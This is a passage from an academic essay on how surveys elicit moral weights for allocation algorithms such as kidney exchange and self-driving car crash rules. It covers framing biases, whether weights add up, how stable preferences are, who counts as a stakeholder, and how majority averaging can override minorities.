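Her view is the same in both columns, but need gets over half as much weight again when the list divides it into three.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Marttunen and colleagues cite several studies in which a single objective's weight, averaged over a large group, was close to an equal share. However, in their own analysis of 61 real environmental and energy decisions, they found no sign that people tend to weight all objectives equally. The splitting bias itself has better support, since it appeared in all five experiments on it that they reviewed. But most research on such biases used students and imaginary decisions.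 WeBuildAI's participants also mostly compared whole recipients, which is closer to the method where Weber and colleagues found a smaller effect.

Even without any bias, overlapping features can mislead someone reading the results. Suppose a model gives weights of 0.5 each to income, poverty and food access, and 0.9 to travel time. The three measures of need have a combined weight of 1.5, and a neighbourhood that is worst on one of them is often near the worst on the others. Ranking the features separately therefore understates the importance of need and puts travel time first.

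According to Marttunen and colleagues, the splitting bias has appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it. Instead of relying on such instructions, some researchers ask for weights in stages. Participants first decide how much need should count relative to travel time and other broad concerns, without seeing the measures of need. They then divide the points for need among income, poverty and food access.

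Grouping related features can create a bias in the other direction. If someone splits 100 points equally among need, travel and the history of past donations, travel time gets about 33 points, while each of the three measures of need gets about 11. People may also find it harder to weigh an abstract word such as "need" than a concrete poverty rate. Researchers could avoid both problems by merging the three measures into one index before anyone sees them, but someone would have to choose the formula. A participant who cared about access to fresh food but not about income also couldn't express that.

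It isn't always clear which answer is mistaken. Weber and colleagues say the bias occurs because a detailed description makes attributes more noticeable and easier to recall. But a volunteer who reads "food access" may remember, correctly, that some neighbourhoods have no grocery shop, and decide that need matters more than she had thought. If her weights differ between two lists, we can tell that the list affected her answer, but not which list brought her closer to her considered view.

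### Whether listing a feature suggests that it may count

A feature's name may also affect its weight. Marttunen and colleagues report some evidence that people give environmental and social objectives more weight than economic ones, possibly because they sound more ethical, and especially when the survey doesn't make the consequences clear. "Years of life gained" and "age" might get different reactions for the same reason, even if each participant inferred one from the other. Researchers can test this by giving different people different wordings, though this requires a larger sample.

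More worryingly, participants might treat a feature's presence as a hint that it is acceptable for an algorithm to use it, as they might have done with alcohol in the kidney study. If the profiles had mentioned religion, a participant might have been shocked or might have assumed that the researchers had a good reason for including it.

There is little evidence on how the list of features changes the weights. Listing gender may have encouraged Bigman and Gray's participants to favour women when they had to choose, but they may have favoured women already. The splitting experiments show that describing something in more detail can increase its weight. But people can notice a feature without thinking it legitimate, as when someone notices religion on a patient's file because it shouldn't be there.

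A direct test would randomly vary whether participants see drinking mentioned in kidney patients' profiles, then ask everyone whether an allocation policy may consider drinking. None of the kidney, food or crash studies described so far did this. If approval were higher among people who saw drinking mentioned, the cause would still be unclear, because the profiles might have reminded them of a good reason to consider it or implied that the researchers approved of considering it. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses a similar complication in experiments that tell only one group about a feature, such as a politician's corruption, because mentioning the feature can also change what people pay attention to.

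To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell a third group that a computer had picked the features at random from a long list that included some no hospital should use. If approval were lower in this group than among people who saw the same profiles without the message, the hint would probably be part of the reason. The message might also lead some people to take the survey less seriously.

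Researchers who want weights as well as a test can randomly vary which features appear, as Peterson did with his candidates. They can then see whether age counts for less when the profile also lists dependents, and they don't have to rely on one list. But participants will again guess at whatever a profile leaves out. This method also needs more answers, because if each feature appears in half of the questions, independently of the others, any two appear together in only a quarter of them, and any three in an eighth.

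## Whether a list of weighted features captures moral judgment

Even if a survey showed participants every feature they care about, at sensible levels and in a realistic mix, its weights could still misrepresent them, because the weights also depend on the formula chosen to combine the features. Most of the models described so far use a weighted sum, so having two dependents raises a patient's utility by the same amount whether she is 30 or 70, and whether she has waited one year or ten.

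A weighted sum of features assumes both linearity and additivity. Linearity means that each extra unit of a feature counts the same, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. Additivity means that a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. A model can be additive without being linear, for example by giving five points for having any dependents, however many, and adding those points to the rest. The main philosophical objections are to additivity.

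### Kagan's additive fallacy

In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticises a common use of the contrast test, which compares two cases that differ in only one feature.

1. Philosophers who find that a feature changes the verdict in one pair of cases often conclude that it matters in every case. If the verdict stays the same, they conclude that it never matters.
2. This works only if the feature makes the same contribution everywhere.
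3. The usual ground for believing that is the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features.
4. Nobody has shown that features combine by addition, and some cases suggest that they don't.
5. A verdict about one pair therefore doesn't settle what the feature does elsewhere.

Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die, but the difference seems not to matter in some cases of self-defence. Suppose an attacker will murder you unless you push him into a pit, or unless you keep quiet while he walks into one. Both seem permissible. Self-defence may remove the extra reason against killing, as if multiplying its weight by zero.

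A defender of addition can say that pushing the attacker is still worse, by the usual amount, than letting him fall, but that self-defence outweighs the objection to either. If so, some lesser threat should justify letting him fall but not pushing him. Anyone who finds that plausible can still hold that the weights add up.

Whether features add also depends on the scale. In the kidney study's three-weight model, each drawback multiplies a patient's score, which is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from her utility. So evidence that features multiply isn't always evidence against a sum. But no change of scale can produce a sum if a feature counts in some cases and not in others, or if it reverses direction.

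### Dancy's holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that such reversals are normal. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Ordinary reasons for action behave the same way. The fact that a place will be deserted can be a reason to go there or to stay away. Dancy says we should expect moral reasons to work like these other reasons unless somebody shows that they are different. He concludes that a feature that favours an option in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. He calls this view holism.

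People who think having children should count usually count it in a patient's favour. But an algorithm that adds points for dependents would also add them for a patient who beats his children, even if they would be safer without him.

Philosophers such as Roger Crisp reply that examples like this misdescribe the reason. On their view, the reason is that some children need this parent, and that always counts. Their reply relies on the earlier distinction between basic and derivative relevance, with holism true only of derivative features. Dancy can answer that the list of qualifications may never end, and that a condition which allows a reason to count isn't part of the reason.

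Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give a different reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They argue that holism is compatible with exact rules, because a rule can state when a feature counts. I find this reply the most useful for someone building an algorithm, because a program can include conditions as well as weights.

Even if Crisp's reply is right about morality and adding up weighted features works for an ideal list, addition could still fail for the list the program actually has. A hospital's records might contain the number of a patient's dependents, but probably not how much they need her.

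### Testing addition on the kidney scores

Freedman and colleagues didn't test additivity, but the scores they estimated from pooled choices between eight patients allow a simple test. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1. Heavy drinking alone reduces it to 0.103, and cancer in remission alone reduces it to 0.236. If the two effects were independent, both together would give 0.103 × 0.236, or 0.024. The fitted score is 0.036, nearly 50% higher, as if each drawback counted less against a patient who already had the other.

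For 70-year-olds, the same calculation gives the opposite result. If the effects were independent, a heavy drinker with cancer would score 0.0039, but the fitted score is 0.0028, so the second drawback seems to lower the score more than it would on its own.

Another test is to give both patients the same extra drawback. In a sum, anything the two patients share cancels out, so the ratio of their scores should stay the same. These ratios also come from the published scores:

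| Patients compared | Ratio without the third drawback | Ratio when both patients have it |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 and drinks heavily, against aged 70 and rarely drinks | 1.47 (both healthy) | 1.48 (both with cancer) |
| Has cancer and rarely drinks, against healthy and drinks heavily | 2.29 (both aged 30) | 2.12 (both aged 70) |
| Aged 30 with cancer, against aged 70 and healthy | 3.37 (both light drinkers) | 3.15 (both heavy drinkers) |

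The ratios hardly change. The three-weight model, which assumes addition, also gives the young heavy drinker with cancer a score of 0.038, close to the fitted 0.036. The first test failed because it relied on the score of the patient with no drawbacks, who is further ahead of the others than a sum would predict, just as the patient with all three drawbacks is further behind than a sum would predict.

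Disagreement between participants could explain both gaps. Nearly everyone chooses a patient who is better in every respect, so comparisons involving the best or worst patient are lopsided. When each patient has some advantage, people who care most about age and people who care most about drinking choose differently, so the totals are closer to even. Pooled scores will then have wide gaps at the ends and narrow ones in the middle, even if every participant adds up features perfectly.

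The difference between 0.024 and 0.036 is very weak evidence against addition, because it is one result from one small set of features and describes pooled answers rather than any one person's reasoning. Pooling also makes the steady ratios weak evidence for addition, since people who combine features in opposite ways could cancel each other out.

### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to learn how individuals combine features. Each participant imagined advising a hospital committee on kidney allocation. They said which features should and shouldn't count, reacted to others the interviewers suggested, and then made three choices between two patients while explaining their reasons.

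The profiles gave six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, years of waiting, past serious crimes and expected working hours after the transplant. The first comparison set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everybody, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. These participants also split on them, 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

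Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. They seem to have taken this threshold from the interviewers, who had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

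A yes-or-no rule for dependents breaks linearity but not additivity. Another participant's rule was a bigger problem for any weighted sum. He or she looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 14 | 1 |
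| R | 18 | 0 |

P beats Q and Q beats R on dependents. But P and R are eight years apart in age, so R beats P. No formula, however complicated, can produce this cycle if it gives each patient a single score.

Other remarks are weaker evidence against a weighted list. One participant said that waiting time counted for more in the third comparison than in the second because the patients' other features were closer together. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a change in the feature's importance, but a fixed weight on waiting time will also decide more cases when the other differences are small. Two participants said that child dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which suggests that the children are too. The list may simply be missing the children's ages, rather than an interaction between two features.

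Most participants thought working hours were irrelevant or unfair to consider. One who had ruled them out reconsidered during a comparison, because being able to work might indicate a better quality of life. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

The interviews also gave some support for weights. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features was closest to what they did, although they couldn't give exact weights. But people's explanations may not match how they choose, and some participants described the policy they would recommend rather than how they decided themselves. Each interview included only three comparisons, too few to show which formula fits any participant best.

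### Whether a better formula predicts better

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* builds thresholds and interactions into a model of each person. The model learns how many points each level of a feature is worth, lets one feature change the points for the others, and then compares the totals. In one participant's model, years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents, and the first dependent counted for much more than the second.

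For that person, the new model predicted 78% of choices and an ordinary linear model predicted 76%. Averaged over everyone, both models predicted 90% of choices in the first of two datasets. In the second, the new model predicted 90% and the linear model predicted 89%.

The researchers also tested the models on five simulated decision-makers whom they had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. The linear model still predicted 85% of those choices, compared with 89% for the new model. A formula can therefore be wrong and still predict most answers, probably because many pairs of patients are easy and any sensible rule gives the same result. The choice of formula still matters for the pairs on which the formulas disagree, which may be few, because it decides which patient gets the kidney.

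The researchers assumed that more of a feature always pushes the choice in the same direction, so the new model wasn't designed to find the reversals Dancy describes.

### Asking the same question ten times

A formula can also fit badly because the person hasn't settled on a view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. They analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

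The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's choices that went to the patient they chose more often, so eight choices out of ten gives 80%. When most features clearly favoured one patient, people almost never changed their answers. On the second study's three contested pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. A person who chose at random ten times would still score about 62% on average, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

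People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. In one contested pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1. People also changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar totals. The Bradley-Terry model would predict this for someone with fixed weights, since it treats the choice as nearly random when the totals are close.

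To see whether the weights themselves had changed, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. People may therefore disagree with themselves almost as much as they disagree with others, though this comparison doesn't establish that.

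However, the comparisons between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparisons within a person used models fitted to one session each, which had far less data and more error. To check how much this matters, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed only about 88% of the time, so more than half of the apparent disagreement within a person may come from fitting models to so few answers.

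### Noise or a change of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people. They analysed 404 participants who had given valid answers in at least three sessions, and used patient profiles with eight features. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

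The researchers divided participants by how stable their repeated answers were and how stable the models fitted to each session were. They split the sample at the median on both measures, so about half the participants had to count as unstable on each, however stable people were in general.

| Repeated answers | Models from each session | Participants | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
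| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with large changes in their importance |

Participants who relied on fewer features over time may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. An algorithm should follow their later answers if they were learning, but their earlier ones if they were tiring. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

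The difference affects how well an algorithm can represent someone. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group in the table than for the first. Models for the last group also tended to become less accurate as more questions passed after training.

### Seeing the crash from inside the car

Some changes in people's answers are more systematic. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of others buying such cars but were less keen to buy one themselves.

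In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers in Dilemma Situations From Different Perspectives*, Noora Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) varied the viewpoint from which participants saw a crash. When participants saw it as a pedestrian, they preferred that the car endanger its occupants rather than themselves. But they didn't show the same preference for saving themselves when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. The effect appeared only in some situations and was stronger for human drivers than for self-driving cars.

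Simple selfishness doesn't explain this pattern well, because a selfish pedestrian would sacrifice other pedestrians too. Taking the pedestrian's place may have reminded people that the occupants chose to travel by car and the pedestrians didn't. If so, people noticed a reason they had overlooked, which may have improved their answers.

The Moral Machine showed crashes as an onlooker would see them, so participants' weak preference for sparing pedestrians reflects how onlookers weigh pedestrians against passengers. A person's weights may be stable within each viewpoint but differ from one viewpoint to another. Researchers would then have to decide which viewpoint an algorithm should represent, or ask people to judge without knowing where they would be in the crash.

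### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half of a survey's participants care only about age and the other half only about drinking. On average, the two features get equal weight. An algorithm using these average weights would give the same score to a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, although every participant clearly prefers one of them.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposes a remedy using the same survey answers as the earlier kidney study. She estimates a distribution of weights instead of a single set. The distribution describes the average weight on each feature, how much people differ, and which weights tend to go together. Whenever a donor and patient join the exchange, her algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's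 kidney. These weights don't represent the donor's own opinions. The algorithm still arranges as many transplants as possible.

In 50 simulations of each algorithm, Freedman used the sampled weights to rank the patients who received kidneys from 1, the best of the eight kinds of patient, to 8, the worst. The median rank was 3.24 with her method, 3.66 with a single set of scores, and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored the survey. All three matched about 62% of patients. With a single set of scores, healthy young light drinkers almost always got a match, while her method favored them less strongly.

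The ranking results favour the new method by design, because they measure success by the same sampled weights that the method is built to satisfy. The method does take account of minorities whom a single set of scores would always overrule. But it still models every sampled person as adding up weighted features, so it allows for disagreement only about the weights. It also assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, which fits badly if people fall into two camps with hardly anyone between them. Lee and colleagues avoided that assumption by modelling each participant separately and combining the models' choices by vote.

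### Three faults that look alike

Dickerson and colleagues report that in a set of 14 questions about which patient should get a kidney, 17.3% of human answers favored the less popular patient. Some of those answers may reflect disagreement between people, and some may come from individuals wavering in their own judgments. Pooled answers can't separate the two.

A similar problem arises when a model fits one person's answers badly. Suppose a participant's answers suggest that having dependents should raise a young patient's priority but not an old patient's. This pattern could have at least three explanations.

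- **A missing feature.** She assumes that a younger patient's children are small and an older patient's have grown up. What she cares about is how much the children need their parent.
- **A wrong formula.** She believes that older patients shouldn't gain priority through their families, even if they are raising small children. Her view depends on a combination of features.
- **An unsettled respondent.** She has no firm view about dependents, and the pattern in her answers is luck.

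To tell these apart, researchers could give each participant the same comparisons in several sessions, including some that directly test whether participants add up weighted features. For example, participants could choose between a patient with more years to gain and a patient with more dependents, first when both are 30 and then when both are 70, with the years gained and the dependents unchanged. The shared age cancels out in any weighted sum, so it shouldn't affect the participant's choice. In some sessions, the profiles would also say that all the children are under ten.

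| Test | Missing feature | Wrong formula | Unsettled respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair on another day | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | The answer often changes |
| Change the age that both patients share | Her choice changes | Her choice changes | No steady pattern |
| Do the same, but state the children's ages | Her choice stops changing | Her choice still changes | No steady pattern |

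Participants would need to judge each pair several times, since even a person with a firm view will make occasional mistakes. The second column may also be too simple, because a missing feature can make a participant look unsettled. She might guess that the children are small on Monday and grown up on Thursday, and answer differently each time. If so, her answers should become steadier once she knows the children's ages.

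If a participant's answers keep changing even when the ages are stated, the researchers could show her two conflicting answers and ask which she stands by, and why. If she gives a reason and keeps to that answer in later sessions, she has probably made up her mind. If she says either patient could be chosen, she may have consistently seen the two as equal, and could have said so earlier if she had been offered a coin flip.

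All this requires many questions, so researchers may let a program choose each new comparison based on earlier answers, a technique called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its success depends on what the program assumes about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. A program that selects the most informative comparisons will often choose close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found people's answers least stable. If it also assumes that features add up, it will predict the same answer to a question at two different ages, and so may not ask both.

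## Who should choose the features, and with what authority

Researchers can learn what participants think by asking careful questions, but that doesn't establish why an algorithm should follow those participants instead of somebody else. Whoever supplied the features in the kidney, food and crash studies gained influence over decisions about people who weren't consulted.

### Who counts as affected

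An affected stakeholder is a person whose interests the decision changes. This sounds clear until we apply it to a rule for allocating kidneys.

Patients on the waiting list clearly qualify as stakeholders, since the rule may determine whether they live. Donors and their families are harder to classify. A woman whose late brother's kidneys went to strangers gains nothing if the rule favours parents over childless patients, though she may care deeply about it. If caring is enough, anyone with a strong opinion is a stakeholder, including a man who just dislikes the idea of drinkers getting kidneys. Lagerspetz (2015) discusses such "nosy" preferences in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* and says a workable definition of harm must exclude them.

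Future patients have as much at stake as present ones, but most are healthy and don't know they will need a kidney, and some aren't born yet. A committee can appoint someone to speak for the unborn, but the unborn can't authorise that person, so Lagerspetz doesn't regard this as participation. Taxpayers help pay for dialysis and transplants, so the rule affects them too, though each gains or loses very little.

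Stakeholders are also hard to separate from the public, because the public includes future patients and taxpayers. The 289 online workers who compared kidney patients had no particular connection to the waiting list, but a few of them will probably need a kidney one day, and most presumably pay taxes.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Dahl also saw how far it could extend, and quoted a friend's half-serious remark that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections because the results affect their countries so much.

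Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) identifies a logical problem with inviting everyone a decision affects to help make it, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a committee can give extra points to patients with dependents, give them to patients in remote areas, or leave the rule alone. Having dependents changes a patient's score only if the committee chooses the first option, and living in a remote area changes it only if the committee chooses the second. The committee would therefore need to know its decision before it knew whom to invite.

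Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, but this makes the group enormous. The money for a transplant programme could instead pay for vaccines or roads, and somebody has to decide which of these options to consider. Goodin accepts that, ideally, nearly every person on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle as a way to draw boundaries between groups of voters, which Goodin's version can't do.

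Goodin also thinks that including too many people does no harm. If a million unaffected people join a vote that matters to only a thousand, they have no reason to prefer either side, so their votes should split evenly and cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people often vote on prejudice or trivial interests. Even random votes rarely cancel out exactly. Suppose the thousand affected people vote 600 to 400, a margin of 200. If the million others vote by tossing coins, their votes will typically be about 1,000 apart, in either direction, and will reverse the affected group's decision about 42% of the time.

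One response is to give people influence in proportion to their stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine this idea and an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. In the alternative, everyone has the same number of votes and divides them among decisions as they choose. With 100 votes each, a dialysis patient might cast 60 on the rule for allocating kidneys, while a healthy taxpayer might cast one. Officials would not have to measure each person's stake, but a healthy person who badly wanted to keep kidneys from drinkers could also cast 60.

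### Who has a legitimate claim to be heard

Another response is to ask who is owed something by the system. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test a common definition from technology design in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*. Under this definition, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Their example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison counts as a stakeholder, because inflated predictions would bring him more prisoners. An elected legislator might not count, because she never uses the program and it may never affect her. To rule out any effect on the legislator, they imagine that the people of Earth have elected an alien who lives light-years away and has nothing to gain or lose.

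Ajmani and colleagues propose that a legitimate stakeholder is someone to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This definition excludes the prison owner, because the system owes him only what it owes everybody. The table applies both definitions to a kidney rule. The middle column follows from the discussion above, and the last column is a judgment that others could dispute.

| Group | Does the rule change their interests? | Does the transplant system owe them something in particular? |
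|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting | Yes, enormously | Yes, a fair chance of treatment |
| Donors and their relatives | Sometimes, as when a friend's transplant depends on an exchange | Yes, to use the kidney as they were led to expect |
| Future patients | Yes, but nobody knows who they are | Probably the same as it owes present patients |
| Taxpayers | Slightly | Yes, to spend their money sensibly |

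The obligation test handles donors better because it explains why a relative who gains nothing might still deserve a hearing. It works less well for the legislator. Ajmani and colleagues count her as legitimate because voters elected her to make policy. Her election gives her authority over the program, but it isn't obvious that the program therefore owes her anything. The test also doesn't settle how much influence each group should have. A taxpayer is owed careful spending, but that doesn't make his claim to decide whether dependents should count as strong as a patient's.

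### Patients, professionals and minorities

These distinctions matter more because different groups give different answers. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, surveyed 908 kidney patients in Britain, 113 health professionals, 48 living donors or relatives of dead donors, and 41 carers. Each questionnaire had nine pairs of patients, who differed in waiting time, tissue match, dependents, age and other illnesses.

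The patients favoured people who had waited longer, matched the kidney better, had dependents or were younger. Professionals differed from patients on some features, and patients differed among themselves. Professionals and white majority patients clearly favoured a better tissue match, while ethnic minority patients did not. Carers and donors did not clearly favour it either, but those samples were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate preference.

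Clark and colleagues converted each preference into years of waiting. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Difference between two patients | Worth to white majority patients | Worth to ethnic minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Better match, adding one percentage point to kidney survival | 1.54 years (1.19 to 1.90) | 0.17 years (−0.82 to 1.17) |
| One more dependent | 1.32 years (1.05 to 1.59) | 2.42 years (1.40 to 3.44) |
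| Moderate instead of severe disease affecting life expectancy | 15.86 years (13.87 to 17.85) | 10.25 years (4.96 to 15.53) |

The intervals for dependents overlap, so that difference may be due to chance. The difference over tissue match is large enough to change who gets a kidney. According to the questionnaire, 90% of perfectly matched kidneys survive for a year, compared with 86% of poorly matched ones. White majority patients gave that four-point difference as much weight as about six years of waiting, while minority patients gave it as much weight as about eight months. If one patient has a perfect match and another has a poor match but has waited three years longer, the white majority patients' weights favour the first patient and the minority patients' weights favour the second.

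Minority patients in Britain are less likely to find a close match, partly because people from ethnic minorities donate fewer organs. These patients' answers don't show whether they were protecting their own chances or had noticed an unfairness that other patients had no reason to think about.

White patients were also overrepresented, making up 92.3% of patients who gave their ethnicity, compared with 79.7% of kidney patients nationally. Correcting this wouldn't help minority patients much, because even a perfectly representative sample would mostly reflect the majority's view. Averaging the two groups' values, weighted by the survey's proportions, makes a percentage point of kidney survival worth about 1.4 years of waiting. Using the national proportions makes it worth about 1.3 years.

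Other studies suggest that patients and the public may differ. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012) asked 37 Australian patients in six groups to name and rank their own criteria. The participants came up with 23 and rarely argued for getting the most health from each kidney. By contrast, in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, 51.3% of respondents chose prognosis or maximum benefit as the most important criterion, and 21% chose waiting time. The countries and methods differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

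### The American exercise on organ allocation

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. In 2022 it asked people to help set the weights for a new kidney policy, one of the few times an official body has used such an exercise.

The existing rules sort patients into classes. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) explains that this draws hard boundaries between types of patients, and that OPTN wants to replace the classes with one score that takes all the attributes into account together. It calls this approach continuous distribution. In simplified form, the score is

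$$S = \sum_F w_F\, r_F$$

Here $r_F$ is the patient's rating on attribute F, from 0 to 1, and $w_F$ is the attribute's weight. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022) says the ratings put attributes as different as blood type and waiting time on a common scale.

A workgroup from OPTN's kidney and pancreas committees chose the attributes. The workgroup spent 2020 and much of 2021 selecting them and building the rating scales, according to the pancreas report from OPTN (2022). Its choices had to fit the National Organ Transplant Act and federal regulations. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Concept Paper* (Larkin and White, 2021) described how the committees were identifying attributes, and OPTN took public comments on it from 3 August to 30 September 2021, before the exercise.

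The weighting exercises came next, during the public comment period in winter 2022, with one for kidneys and one for pancreases. OPTN (2022) calls the kidney version a community prioritization exercise. Because the exercises were part of a consultation, participants were self-selected, not sampled to represent patients or the public. People who already follow transplant policy probably found it easier to take part than patients who had just started dialysis.

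Participants weighed attributes using the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two attributes at a time and say how much more important one is. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as waiting time and four times as important as distance, and that waiting time is twice as important as distance. The weights are then in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. When a person's comparisons are inconsistent, the method finds weights that fit them as well as possible.

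A participant who weighs attributes in this way has no direct control over the rating scales, which can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the public gives waiting time 20 points out of 100. If the rating rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years, someone who has waited five years gets 10 points. If it reaches 1 at five years, the same person gets all 20. The committee's choice of scale can therefore double the points this patient gets from the same public weight.

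The results didn't bind the committees. OPTN's slides from summer 2022 list the results alongside data and public comment. Weaver, Miller and colleagues (2022), who ran the first simulations, say the workgroup met on 29 April 2022 and asked for four scenarios, each with a different set of weights, to compare with current policy. If OPTN had treated the public's weights as final, it would have needed to simulate only one set.

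The analysts reported in October 2022. In summer 2023, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) described the committees' work on a second request for simulations. The kidney policy was still being designed more than a year after people had weighed the attributes.

Later technical work made this design stage much faster. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The researchers could then test thousands of policies, and they built a website where committee members could search for policies that met several goals at once. Committee members could see what a set of weights would do and change it, rather than guess at the consequences of weighing "waiting time" against "distance" in the abstract.

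OPTN had good reasons to keep the final decision. It has to obey the law, and a set of weights that sounds fair might leave more kidneys unused. But keeping the final decision makes the public's role advisory, so the exercise can't by itself show that patients or the public authorised the policy. Some groups used the consultation to question the choice of features. When OPTN ran a similar exercise for livers, the American Society of Transplantation (2023) commented on which groups of patients, such as children, OPTN had asked people to weigh.

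### From a say to authority

People who favour participation sometimes want more than an advisory role. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are owed a say in rules that bind them.
2. A list of features is such a rule, because it determines which facts about them can count.
3. If people choose a list through a fair process, that list should govern.
4. An algorithm should therefore use the features that the people bound by it have chosen.

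The argument is attractive partly because somebody has to choose the features, and engineers have no obvious right to do it. But each premise is open to objection.

### Rights against majorities

Even if people are owed a say in the rules that bind them, there may be rules that nobody is entitled to make. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that we should ask what a decision may permissibly do before we ask whom it affects. If it would be wrong to deny someone a kidney because of her religion, it would still be wrong if she could vote on the policy.

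The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took this approach in 2017. When a crash is unavoidable, Rule 9 of its guidelines prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule removes several of the Moral Machine's factors, including age, before anyone can weigh them. Leventhal's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018) points out that the Moral Machine's results clash with the commission's recommendation. How many people reject the recommendation depends on whether the survey lets them choose equal treatment.

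The opposite worry is that somebody also has to define rights, and commission members, like engineers, are unelected. The right list of features may also differ between decisions. British kidney policy has favoured younger adults since 2006, and many people who accept that would object to a car that did the same. A defender of Rule 9 can say that a car's designers know nothing about a pedestrian's needs, whereas a hospital is choosing between patients who all need treatment. Someone still has to persuade others of that argument, and it would be strange to exclude the public from the discussion.

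A majority can also override a minority without violating anyone's rights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton (2023) study algorithms that average everyone's weights, as the voting system trained on Moral Machine data does. They imagine two groups whose members all share their group's preferences. When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly.

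Suppose two-thirds of people care only about waiting time, one-third care only about tissue match, and both features are on the same scale. Averaging their weights gives 2/3 to waiting time and 1/3 to tissue match. When one patient has waited longer and the other has a better match, the better-matched patient wins only if her advantage in matching is more than twice the other's advantage in waiting. If the differences between patients, plotted with one feature on each axis, point equally often in every direction, the minority gets its preferred patient in about 30% of these disputes.

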